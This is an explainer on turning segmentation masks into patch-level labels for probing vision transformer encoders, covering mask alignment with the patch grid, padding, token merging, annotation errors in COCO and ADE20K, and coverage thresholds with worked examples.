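# Which image patches count as object patches: building patch labels from segmentation masks for probing vision encoders

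## What a patch label says, and what it does not

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Other software can use these vectors to name what is in the picture, trace its outline or answer questions about it, and a network used this way is called a vision encoder. To find out what the vectors contain, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on them and check how well it predicts some property of the image, such as whether a given square shows a dog. The probe has to learn from squares for which the answer is already known. Usually nobody has labeled the squares individually, so researchers compute each square's label from a pixel-by-pixel outline of the dog.

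### From patches to tokens

The squares, called patches, tile the image without gaps or overlap, so an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of width $P$. ViT-B/16, the model behind several of the results below (B for "base" size, 16 for the patch width), takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Other encoders use a finer grid. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) probes DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained without human labels, on images of 518 by 518 pixels with 14-pixel patches, or 1,369 patches per image.

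A 16×16-pixel colour patch consists of 768 numbers, three for each pixel. A learned linear map turns them into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the grid. The sum is the patch's token. Most encoders also have one extra token, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final value represents the whole image.

Up to this point a token depends on its own patch and on nothing else in the picture. That changes in the first layer. Each layer (ViT-B/16 has 12) contains self-attention, which computes three vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is

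$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so $o_i$ is a weighted average of material from all the tokens, with more weight on those whose keys match the query. The layer adds this average to the old token, then runs each token separately through a small feed-forward network. Several such mechanisms, the attention heads, work side by side in each layer.

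So a single layer is enough for any token to pick up something from any patch, but how much it picks up has to be measured. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far across the image each head reaches. Even the lowest layers mix short-range heads with heads that span the picture, and in the highest layers all heads are long-range. The adding step counteracts this mixing, since it keeps a copy of the old token in the new one. In the models with a class token, the final tokens of patches away from the image's edge still resembled their own patch more than any other.

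### Probes and masks

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the encoder's weights, runs images through the encoder, and trains a classifier on the tokens from one layer. The simplest probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$ from a token $z$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability and only $w$ and $b$ are learned. A high score on new images shows that the property can be read linearly from the tokens, but it does not show whether the encoder uses the property.

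Patch labels come from a segmentation mask, which records the object or class each pixel belongs to. An instance mask marks one object (this dog), while a semantic mask marks a whole class (all dog pixels, however many dogs there are). A patch's coverage is the fraction of its pixels inside the object. The researcher's coverage rule determines which patches count as object patches, and the rest are background patches. How the rule should treat a patch that is one third dog is a separate question.

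Most of the masks discussed later come from three datasets. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, with an instance mask for each object from a fixed list of categories. ADE20K also links parts to whole objects and flags partly occluded objects. Singal (2026) uses these annotations, along with ADE20K's instance masks and object classes, in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) introduces a dataset with masks for object parts. According to that paper, ADE20K has part masks for 80 object categories and the older PartImageNet has them for 158.

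### What background tokens contain

A patch label describes the pixels in a patch, but the probe receives a token that the encoder has averaged with every other token in the image several times. The label doesn't describe what information the token gained from other patches.

The difference between what a patch shows and what its token encodes is clearest in the last layer of a classifier. A ViT-B/16 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet ends in a classification head that predicts the class from the class token. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) gave that head single patch tokens instead, without retraining it. The model classified 84.20% of the validation images correctly with the class token, compared with 75.75% on average with a patch token and 80.16% at the best patch. The average covers the whole grid, so many of those patches must have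 shown background such as grass, wall or sky.

Earlier layers behaved differently. Ghiasi and colleagues show a feature in layer 5 that responds to gravel throughout a picture but not to the lizard in the middle of it, and they conclude that the mixing happens almost entirely at the end. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports results consistent with this on the same architecture. Linear probes did best at layers 5 and 6 for object boundaries and at layer 8 for depth, and both collapsed at layer 12. A patch label that suits a token from layer 6 may therefore be a poor fit for the last-layer token of the same patch.

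An earlier result from Raghu and colleagues conflicts with this. They trained probes to predict the image's class from single patch tokens, and the probes did poorly in models with a class token and well only in models trained with averaged patch tokens instead. Much of the difference may arise because Raghu and colleagues fitted new probes on ten images per class, while Ghiasi and colleagues reused a head trained on the full training set. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, also reused the trained head, on ViT-B/32 (the same design with 32-pixel patches, and the size Raghu and colleagues had probed). The correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patch tokens in the last block.

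Unlike the earlier studies, Vilas and colleagues split the tokens into object and background, using the semantic masks in ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet. The correct class ranked first for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens. This gap is much smaller than one would expect from the difference in pixels.

A background token might point to the object's class because it received object information through attention, or because the background is itself a good clue, as open water is for a speedboat. When Vilas and colleagues cut all attention between different patch tokens, the overall rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give, so a patch on its own is useless here. When they instead deleted the object tokens from the input, the rate for background tokens fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so more than two thirds of the effect remained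 without the object. Background tokens evidently pool clues from one another, so a background token that yields the right class is weak evidence that information travelled out of the object.

The 38.68% may be somewhat too high. The remaining tokens kept their position information, so the positions of the deleted tokens still showed the object's rough outline. If the sorting rule also put patches containing slivers of the object in the "background" group, those parts of the object were never deleted.

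*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 2% of the tokens in a large DINOv2 model have a norm (the length of the vector) roughly ten times that of the others. They tend to sit on patches that look just like their neighbours, typically in uniform background. Probes recovered the patch's position from 22.8% of these tokens, against 41.7% of ordinary ones, and reconstructed its pixels less accurately. But high-norm tokens were better for predicting the image's class. On a dataset of aircraft models, a probe on one high-norm token per image reached 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for one ordinary token. On ImageNet there was hardly any difference (69.0% against 65.8%), so ordinary tokens were already quite good for predicting broad categories. The paper suggests that the network reuses tokens that carry little information to store information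 about the whole image.

As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues proposed training with a few spare tokens, called registers, that take over the storage, and the high-norm tokens then disappear. But Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) report in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that the background remains tied to the image's class. They took ImageNet images with one annotated object, found the patch whose token is most similar to the class token, and checked whether it lies in the object's bounding box. It did for 42.7% of images in a ViT, 41.5% in a ViT with registers, and 68.4% in a ResNet, an older type of network without self-attention. A box also includes some background, so the share of top patches that lie on the object itself can only be lower.

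Similarity to the class token is a looser measure than correct classification, but Shi and colleagues also tested how much the pixels under the highest-scoring patches matter. They blanked out the highest-scoring half of the patches in the input image and ran the model again, and accuracy rose slightly. The pixels under those patches had contributed almost nothing, even though their tokens matched the class token best. Attention seems to be responsible for at least part of this gap. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT, the top patch fell in the box for 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but accuracy dropped by more than eight points.

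Object patches are still not interchangeable with the rest. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives patch tokens from an image encoder. When they replaced the tokens on the target object, about 8% of the total, with an uninformative average, the smaller of the two LLaVA models named the object in 19.44% of cases, down from 58.10%. Replacing the same number of random tokens reduced the rate only to 56.58%. The language model could therefore make little use of whatever the background tokens contained about the object.

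Tokens can also lose information about their own patch. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a training objective used by DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches. The objective made colour and texture harder to read from the last layer's tokens in the two larger models, but caused no such general loss in the two smaller ones. In SigLIP2, an encoder trained to match images with text, three patch tokens at the same grid positions in every image summarise the whole image, according to *RADIO1D* (2026). A mask still labels those three patches by the part of the image they cover.

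### Three questions for a probe

In a photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky, a patch well away from the plane has three correct labels: it is not an object patch, its patch class is sky, and its image class is aeroplane. A probe might read all three from the same token, each along a different direction of the vector. A probe that locates the aeroplane perfectly therefore doesn't show that the sky tokens lack information about the aeroplane, because the direction it uses can be unaffected by that information.

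Testing whether a probe can tell if an object is under a patch requires a yes or no label for every patch, and therefore a complete mask of the object. If the label is for a class ("any aeroplane"), the mask must include every example in the image. If the annotators missed a second aeroplane, its patches are labelled "no", and a probe that correctly detects it appears to be finding aeroplane in the background. Schaumlöffel and colleagues report missing objects and coarse masks in COCO's validation images, which they corrected before running their experiments.

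**Which class is under this patch?** Answering this requires a class label for each patch, and the semantic mask must cover everything that is scored, including areas such as the sky and the runway. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) studies language models that take images as input. It trains a separate linear probe for each layer to predict the class of every patch, then reassembles the predictions into a map of the image. Treating unannotated pixels as a "background" class trains the probe on false labels, because a missing annotation gives no information about what the pixels show.

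**Can the image's class be read from this token?** To test this, researchers label every token with the image's class, so training requires no mask. *ClasSAE* (2026) labels the tokens of DINOv3 this way to learn features that each stand for one class, and calls the scheme deliberately naive. Some of the features still respond only to the region that shows their class, as in a picture of a Siamese cat beside a terrier. That picture also shows the scheme's weak point, since an image with two animals does not have one class. After training, the researcher uses a mask to sort the tokens into object and background and compare their scores.

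Confusing the first question with the third can easily lead to a wrong conclusion. If a probe outputs "aeroplane" on a sky token, that output is wrong for the first question but correct for the third.

Even with the question settled, bad labels can make object information look more common in background tokens than it is. Suppose a probe of the third kind finds the class in 72% of true object tokens and in 20% of tokens whose patches contain no part of the object. If the mask is slightly too tight, some patches labeled background will contain part of the object. Suppose 15% of them do, and the probe finds the class in 72% of their tokens too. The measured background rate is then 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 72% = 27.8%, which is 7.8 points too high because of the mask.

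Labels that mark too many patches as object hide real spread of object information into the background. For example, object information might leak only into the ring of patches next to the object, where the probe finds the class 60% of the time, compared with 20% further out. If the ring makes up a quarter of the background, the correct background rate is 30%. A mask drawn one patch too wide moves the ring into the object group, which lowers the measured background rate to 20% and removes the evidence of the leak.

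With a probe of the first or second kind, the same errors also affect training. A probe trained on the wide mask will classify the ring as object, and that prediction will count as correct on test images whose masks are wide in the same way.

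## Aligning the mask with the patch grid

Even a mask with a perfect outline gives wrong labels if it is a few pixels out of line with the object in the encoder's input image. This happens easily because preprocessing code usually resizes the photograph, often crops it and sometimes pads it. The mask has to go through the same steps with the same dimensions and offsets.

### From mask to coverage

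The first step is to resize the mask by the same factors as the image. Image resizing usually blends neighbouring pixels, but the values in a semantic mask are class numbers, and averaging class 3 and class 7 would give class 5. Each pixel of the resized mask should therefore copy the nearest pixel of the original mask. The mask then needs the same crop corner coordinates as the image and the same padding width on each side.

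In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the segmentation probes train on images that are randomly scaled, cropped at a random position and sometimes flipped horizontally. The code has to draw the random values once and apply them to both the image and its mask. The paper also randomly changes brightness and colour, but only in the image.

Only after all this does the code cut the mask along the patch grid. If $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the coverage of the patch in row $r$ and column $s$ is

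$$c_{rs} = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{patch}(r,s)} m(x,y)$$

*Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) cuts its masks this way, into 196 squares on the same 16-pixel grid as the image. Objects rarely line up with the grid, so most masks cover some patches only partly. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), for instance, labels a patch as object if the mask covers more than half of it. *Retrieve and Segment* (Aravanis, Stojnić et al., 2026) instead keeps the fraction of each patch that is covered and uses it as a weight when averaging patch tokens into one vector per class.

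Shrinking the mask directly to 14 by 14 gives exactly the coverage above if the resizing function uses area averaging, as in *PANC* (2026). Nearest-neighbour resizing uses only one of the 256 pixels in a patch, and bilinear resizing without a smoothing step uses only the middle four. If a lamp post fills a strip 6 pixels wide along the left edge of a patch, the coverage is 0.375, but both of those methods return 0.

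The last step is to match patches to tokens. Encoders return tokens as a list, usually with the patch tokens in row-by-row order and the class token and any registers in front. Singal discards DINOv3's class token and four registers before probing. Code that leaves them in and takes the first 196 entries matches every label to a token five places too early in the list.

To guard against such errors when comparing tokens with raw pixels, Weng and colleagues cut the raw patches from the same pixel array that they normalise and pass to the encoder, and they check that the number of patches equals the number of tokens. Both practices also work for masks, although checking the count alone misses many errors.

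### Shifts and stretches

A mask can give the right number of patches and still be misaligned with the image. *JLD* (2026), which measures how different two images look, runs DINOv2 on images of any size and trims each one around its centre so that both sides are multiples of 14 pixels. A 512 by 384 image loses 4 pixels on the left and 3 at the top, and becomes 504 by 378, or 36 by 27 patches. If someone forgot to trim the mask and divided it into patches from its top left corner, dropping the incomplete ones at the far edges, they would also get 36 by 27 patches, but each label would describe a square 4 pixels to the left of the encoder's patch and 3 pixels above it.

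The effect of a shift depends on the patch width. If a square object 64 pixels wide exactly fills 16 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a mask shifted 4 pixels to the right lowers the coverage of the four leftmost patches to 0.75 and raises the coverage of four background patches on the right to 0.25. No label changes under a rule that requires more than half coverage, but a rule that accepts any object pixel labels those four background patches as object patches.

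A wrong aspect ratio does more damage. A common recipe resizes the short side of the image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If the code does this to a 640 by 480 photograph but squeezes the whole mask into 224 by 224, the two agree only near the middle. A point at $x = 480$, three quarters of the way across, lands at pixel 197 in the image but pixel 168 in the mask, about two patches away. A point at $x = 560$ is cropped out of the image, yet the mask still includes any object there. Checking a few pictures with a centred object would not reveal these errors, so it is better to draw the labels over the encoder's actual input and look at objects near the sides.

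In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) shrank the large images in the scene parsing benchmark so that their shorter side is 512 pixels. A benchmark mask may therefore differ in size from the same image in the full dataset, even before preprocessing.

### Padding

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* crops ADE20K images to 512 by 512 pixels. Because 512 is not divisible by the patch width of 14, the paper pads the images to 518 by 518, which gives a grid of 37 by 37 patches.

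Those 6 pixels of padding limit how much of an edge patch an object can cover. If the code adds all of them on the right and at the bottom, the last column of patches has 8 columns of image pixels and 6 of padding, so its patches are 8/14 image, or 57%. The patch in the bottom right corner is only 64/196 image, or 33%, so its coverage can never reach one half, even if an object fills all of its image pixels. Splitting the padding evenly, with 3 pixels on each side, raises these figures to 79% for edge patches and 62% for corner patches, but 144 patches then contain padding instead of 73.

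The remedy is to leave padding out of the denominator. Let $v$ be 1 for real image pixels and 0 for padding. Then

$$c_{rs} = \frac{\sum m(x,y)\,v(x,y)}{\sum v(x,y)}$$

and the full corner gets a coverage of 1. A patch with no real pixels has no coverage at all and should become an ignored patch, which means that the researcher leaves it out of both training and scoring. It makes sense to ignore patches with very few real pixels too, since two or three pixels are thin evidence for a label.

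LLaVA-1.5 adds more padding. It pads images to a square and resizes them to 336 pixels, giving 24 by 24 tokens, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph then fills 18 of the 24 rows, and a quarter of all tokens show only padding. Labelling these tokens "background" can inflate the probe's accuracy because they are easy to classify. A probe that is right on 80% of the real patches would score 85% if it also got every padding patch right.

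### Resolution and patch size

COCO counts an object as small if its area is below 32 by 32 pixels. The table covers an object of exactly that size, in an image 640 pixels wide, at several common input sizes.

| Long side of input | Patch width | Width of object after resizing | Area of object, in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| 336 | 14 | 16.8 | 1.44 |
| 448 | 14 | 22.4 | 2.56 |
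| 512 | 16 | 25.6 | 2.56 |
| 518 | 14 | 25.9 | 3.42 |

At 224 pixels the object covers at most 0.49 of any patch, and only when it lies entirely inside that patch. A more-than-half rule therefore gives it no object patches wherever it lies, and the same is true of any other small object in an image of that width. At 518 pixels the object spans 1.85 patches in each direction, and at least one patch lies wholly inside it for about 72% of its possible positions.

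Two encoders with different grids are therefore probed with different labels. The coarser grid loses objects that the finer grid keeps, and more of its remaining object patches include some of the surroundings. If the encoder with the finer grid scores higher, the labels may account for part of its lead.

Matching the number of tokens is one way to even this out. *DINOv3* (2025) uses inputs of 512 pixels for encoders with 16-pixel patches and 448 pixels for those with 14-pixel patches. Both give a 32 by 32 grid, so each patch covers the same part of the scene and the labels agree up to rounding. This is why two rows of the table have the same last entry.

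*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* matched every encoder to DINOv2's patches. Its probes predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" scored 72.6% for every encoder, as expected when the labels are identical. CLIP, an encoder OpenAI trained on images and their captions, normally takes 224-pixel inputs, so the paper enlarged the image until its short side was 518 pixels and cut it into several 224-pixel crops.

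This fixes the labels but puts CLIP at some disadvantage. A token can attend only to patches in its own crop, which covers about 19% of a 518-pixel square, and objects that cross a crop's edge reach the encoder in pieces. The best probe reached 82.9% on CLIP and 90.2% on the large DINOv2 model. Some of that gap may come from the crops rather than from anything CLIP failed to learn.

Giving an encoder a larger image than it trained on also affects its results. *DINOv2* (2023) compared encoders trained at 224 and at 416 pixels, using linear probes on ADE20K and ImageNet at various input sizes. The encoder trained at 416 did best at every size, and a short stretch of high-resolution training at the end was almost as good. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) trained models with progressively smaller patches and found that segmentation scores on ADE20K rose steadily as the patches shrank.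 Image classification, which doesn't depend directly on fine outlines, also improved. Smaller patches therefore seem to improve the encoder as well as the labels, and matching the grids removes only the difference in labels.

A minimum object size helps keep a comparison across encoders on the same objects. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) projects each object's mask into every crop of its image and counts the object as present only if it covers more than 256 pixels, the area of one patch. Schaumlöffel and colleagues discard objects below 0.4% of the image area. On LLaVA's grid, that limit is about 1.7 tokens for a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, so some of the remaining objects are still very small. The minimum should be based on the coarsest grid in the study.

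### Encoders that merge tokens or tile the image

The correct patch width for labels can differ from the one in the encoder's name. InternVL-3.5, the other language model that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied, uses pixel shuffle to merge each block of 2 by 2 tokens into one. An input of 448 by 448 pixels then yields 16 by 16 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

A merged token's coverage is the average of its four patches' coverages, so the code has to average before it applies a coverage rule. Suppose the four patches have coverages of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. A more-than-half rule labels three of them as object patches, and a vote among the four labels would then make the merged token "object", even though its coverage is 0.45.

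InternVL-3.5 also splits large images into tiles of 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole picture, so every object appears twice. In an image of 1,344 by 896 pixels, cut into three by two tiles, an object of 84 by 84 pixels has the area of 9 tokens in the tiles. The thumbnail shrinks it to 28 by 42 pixels, or the area of 1.5 tokens, and changes its proportions. Schaumlöffel and colleagues apply the mask to both views because the model could otherwise partly make up for losing an object's tokens in one view by using the other.

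*Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (2026) does the reverse of merging. It doubles the image's width and height before encoding, so each token from an encoder with 16-pixel patches covers only 8 by 8 original pixels. The encoder processes a 512 by 512 pixel scene in four windows of 1,024 tokens each, which the code then lays side by side. The mask can stay at its original size if the code cuts it into 8 by 8 pixel squares.

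Overlapping windows are harder. At test time, *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* moves its window in steps of 298 pixels for 14-pixel patches and 341 for 16-pixel patches. Neither step is a multiple of the patch width, so each window's grid is a few pixels off from the previous window's. This doesn't matter for the paper's own evaluation, which averages the overlapping predictions and scores individual pixels, but anyone who wants patch labels has to compute them separately for each window.

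### How accurate the masks are

Annotation errors remain even when the mask is carefully aligned with the patch grid. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) inspected thousands of COCO masks and catalogued their faults in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. Annotators drew the outlines as polygons by clicking around each object, so the edges are coarse. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so the gap inside a cup's handle is labelled as cup. When something partly hides an object, some masks leave out the thing in front and others include it. Sometimes one mask covers several bananas, or an apple has no mask. The validation set also has 410 pairs of nearly identical masks, often with different labels, such as "chair" and "couch" for the same armchair.

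A roughly drawn mask outline affects patch coverage less when the patch grid is coarse. If a straight edge is off by 3 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide, the error shrinks to about 1 pixel when the image is resized to a width of 224, which changes the coverage of a 16-pixel patch along that edge by about 0.07. With 14-pixel patches at a width of 518, the same error changes coverage by 0.17. A filled hole or a missing object in the mask can flip the labels of whole patches on either grid.

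Singh and colleagues repaired the masks with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines whatever a user marks with a point or a box. They redrew about 900 validation masks (2.4%) using prompts they placed by hand. They also imported objects from LVIS, a more thorough annotation of the same photographs, and added others that detectors had found. The validation set grew from 36,781 to 40,689 objects and the training set from 860,001 to 1,093,027. Only the validation set was checked by hand, so a probe trained on the corrected training masks still learns from unchecked labels.

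Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found 51,487 objects in COCO's validation set, 40% more than in the original annotations. They asked annotators to mark everything that might belong to a class, and had at least 11 people judge each candidate. Part of the increase comes from groups that COCO had marked as a single region. Experts who reviewed 600 of the images estimated that COCO's annotations lacked 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones lacked 6.1%.

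Most of the missing objects are small or doubtful. Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing annotations, but only 2,685 were for objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators clearly agreed on. When the image is resized to an input width of 224, an object 40 pixels high shrinks to 14 pixels, less than the height of one 16-pixel patch. Missing objects are therefore mainly a problem for fine grids. The new annotations are boxes, so they cannot replace masks, but they can show which "background" patches to ignore. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) added more than 200,000 small-object annotations to COCO using models, without manual relabelling.

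COCO looks better at the level of whole images. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked a benchmark that uses COCO annotations to answer whether an object appears in a picture. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. This is compatible with the higher rate of missing objects, because an unmarked second apple changes the patch labels but not the answer to "is there an apple?" The "yes" answers were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, mostly because annotators had mistaken a similar object for the one in question.

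A single expert annotated ADE20K, and Zhou and colleagues measured the expert's consistency by having them annotate 61 images again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. Differences in outline accounted for 5.7% of pixels, differences in naming (a "car" that became a "truck") for 6.0%, and objects present in only one version for 5.9%. The medians were 4.8%, 0.3% and 2.6%, so a few images with large disagreements account for most of the naming differences. Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels in a sample of 20 images.

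These figures roughly indicate how far a probe's score can be trusted. If a probe for patch class agrees with ADE20K on 80% of patches, much of the remaining disagreement could be due to noise in the labels. This noise has less effect on a probe that only has to distinguish one object from its surroundings, because a wrong class name doesn't change the object's outline.

Software can find some labelling errors but produces many false alarms. A detector in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) flagged 377 suspected errors in ADE20K, of which 21 were real. PASCAL VOC, an older dataset of everyday photographs, is well labelled according to the same paper, but experts working with Penquitt and colleagues found that 18.6% of its visible objects were missing from the labels, so a low count from an automatic search is weak evidence that a dataset has few label errors.

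### Unlabelled pixels

ADE20K has 2,693 object and background classes, but its benchmark keeps only the 150 that take up the most pixels. For a probe that predicts the class of each patch, the simplest way to handle pixels from the other classes is to treat them like padding, setting $v$ to 0 so that they are excluded from the coverage.

For a probe that only detects dogs, most of those pixels can be labeled "not dog" if the annotators outlined every dog. COCO's crowd regions are an exception, because they mark a group of objects without outlining each one. A patch inside a crowd of people may show a person or the gap between two people, so it is best ignored.

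### Changing the source of the mask

Better masks can change results even when the models stay the same. Singh and colleagues scored fifty detectors, all trained on the old COCO masks, against the corrected ones. Every detector scored higher, the best one by 7.7 points, and the ranking changed in favour of models that produce sharper outlines. The objects added in Penquitt and colleagues' annotations lowered the COCO scores of all six detectors they tested but left the ranking much the same. A probe's score depends on its test labels in the same way as a detector's.

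Where no human masks exist, a segmentation model can supply them. Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?*, compared masks from different sources. They averaged an encoder's features over each mask in aerial images, gave the resulting object tokens to a language model, and tested how much its answers changed when they deleted the relevant object's token. Higher scores mean a stronger response to deleting the correct token.

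On one dataset, human masks scored 0.049 and masks from a detector combined with SAM scored 0.044, which is not a clear difference. Using all of SAM's masks without a detector scored about zero. SAM alone returned a median of around 1,005 regions per image, compared with 47 human masks, and often split one object into several pieces. The number of tokens explains only part of the low score. On smaller image tiles, Son and colleagues kept only the SAM regions that matched a real object, which left about 33 per tile, compared with 36 human masks. These regions still scored only 0.131, while the human masks scored 0.321.

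The exact outline of the masks made little difference. Widening them by up to two feature-map cells had no clear effect, and neither did replacing them with boxes, even though the boxes had 1.92 times the area of the masks on the second dataset.

Boxes are less suitable for patch labels than for region averages. An average over a whole region can remain useful with some background included, but a patch label describes a single square. If a box has 1.92 times the area of the mask inside it, about 48% of the box is background, and every patch in that background would be labeled as object. Objects in aerial images also overlap little, and Son and colleagues caution that precise masks may matter more in ordinary photographs. A detector combined with SAM is a reasonable substitute when human masks are missing, provided someone checks a sample for split and missed objects.

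## Turning partial coverage into a label

Once the mask and the grid line up, the code can compute each patch's coverage, the share of its pixels that lie inside the object's mask. Researchers then have to decide how much coverage a patch needs to count as an object patch, and papers from 2026 alone do this in at least five different ways.

### Thresholds

Most of these answers compare the coverage $c$ with a fixed threshold $t$:

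$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $t = 0$, one object pixel is enough (the any-pixel rule). With $t = 1/2$, the object has to fill more than half of the patch. The full-coverage rule accepts only patches with $c = 1$.

The any-pixel rule suits experiments that remove an object from the input. Under a stricter rule, a patch containing just the tip of an ear would stay in the input and could reveal the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the any-pixel rule to choose which tokens to replace before asking a language model to name the object. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether a model can still tell which of two objects is on the left after one of them loses its tokens.

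*Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* applies the same rule to photographs that each show one fragment of wall painting on an empty background. The indicator $l_i$ is 1 if the mask has any pixels in patch $i$ and 0 otherwise, and two patch tokens can attend to each other only if $l_i l_j = 1$. This rule keeps all of the painted surface, and the extra background it includes at the fragment's edge does little harm.

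The any-pixel rule is a poor choice for training a probe to recognize object patches. Many of the patches it labels as object show mostly background, and a single stray mask pixel can flip a label.

The more-than-half rule labels each patch as object or background according to which fills most of it, so a few stray pixels don't change the label. *The Explainability Illusion* needs a rule like this because it compares the average class score of the object tokens with that of the background tokens, and each token should count once. The rule can leave a small object with no patches, and then there is no object average to compare. Boundary patches probably don't matter much for the paper's main finding, because the object average was higher in over 90% of images for most of the classifiers and in fewer than 25% for every model trained to match images with captions. One version of the large DINOv2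 model scored 63.5%, just below the paper's 66.7% cut-off for calling a model "aligned", so a different rule might move it into that group.

*Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) also applies the more-than-half rule, using 5,794 photographs of birds. It picks 20 patches per photograph by their place in a learned ordering and measures how many lie on the bird. A looser rule would count more patches as lying on the bird regardless of the ordering, so the paper compares the result with randomly picked patches on the same grid, labelled by the same rule.

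Under the full-coverage rule, object patches contain only the object. Labeling partly covered patches as background would put pieces of the object into the background group, so *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) leaves them out. Its probes, which cover 25 encoders, are trained and scored only on patches with a coverage of 0 or 1. The rule suits the paper's photographs because each has a single dominant object, which usually leaves enough fully covered patches.

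*PANC* is less strict. It needs example tokens of an object and its background, so it labels a patch as object if the patch's coverage is at least 0.6, labels it as background if coverage is at most 0.05, and discards the rest. Some of the paper's smaller experiments lower the object threshold to 0.5.

"At least half" and "more than half" give different labels when an object covers exactly half of a patch. With 16-pixel patches, a straight vertical edge falls in the middle of a patch column in one position out of 16. If the object is exactly three patches wide, this happens on both sides at once, and the object is labeled as four patches wide under "at least half" but two under "more than half".

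### How many patches a square object gets

A simple case shows how far the rules differ. Suppose the object is a square $a$ patches wide, where $a$ is a whole number, with its sides parallel to the grid and its position random. Its left edge then lies a random fraction $u$ of the way across a column of patches. The object covers $1-u$ of that column's width, all of the next $a-1$ columns, and $u$ of the last one. The same holds vertically with a second random fraction $v$. A patch's coverage is its horizontal share times its vertical share, so there are three kinds of patch:

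- $(a-1)^2$ inner patches, with a coverage of 1;
- $4(a-1)$ edge patches, with a coverage of $u$, $1-u$, $v$ or $1-v$;
- four corner patches, with coverages of $uv$, $u(1-v)$, $(1-u)v$ and $(1-u)(1-v)$.

The any-pixel rule accepts all of them, which makes $(a+1)^2$ patches. The full-coverage rule keeps only the $(a-1)^2$ inner ones.

For the more-than-half rule, edge patches on opposite sides have coverages of $u$ and $1-u$, so exactly one of each pair passes. That adds $2(a-1)$ patches. The four corner coverages sum to 1, so at most one corner can pass, and the chance that a particular corner does is

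$$P\left(uv > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \int_{1/2}^{1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2u}\right)du = \frac{1 - \ln 2}{2} \approx 0.153$$

Four corners together give 0.614. The average number of object patches is therefore

$$(a-1)^2 + 2(a-1) + 0.614 \approx a^2 - 0.39$$

The table gives the results for $a = 3$, an object with the area of nine patches. It includes the centre-pixel rule, which labels a patch by its middle pixel. That rule always gives $a^2$ object patches, because the square contains exactly $a$ patch centres in each direction.

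| Rule | Object patches, on average | Share of their pixels that show the object | Share of the object that lies in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel | 16 | 56% | 100% |
| More than half | 8.6 | 86% | 82% |
| Centre pixel | 9 | 84% | 84% |
| Full coverage | 4 | 100% | 44% |

(These figures treat the position as continuous. If the object moves in whole pixels on a 16-pixel grid, it sometimes lines up with the grid exactly, and the averages for any pixel and full coverage become 15.5 and 4.3.)

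So the same object can have four patches or sixteen, depending on the rule. The relative gap is smaller for larger objects. A square ten patches wide gets 121 patches under the any-pixel rule, 99.6 under the more-than-half rule and 81 under the full-coverage rule.

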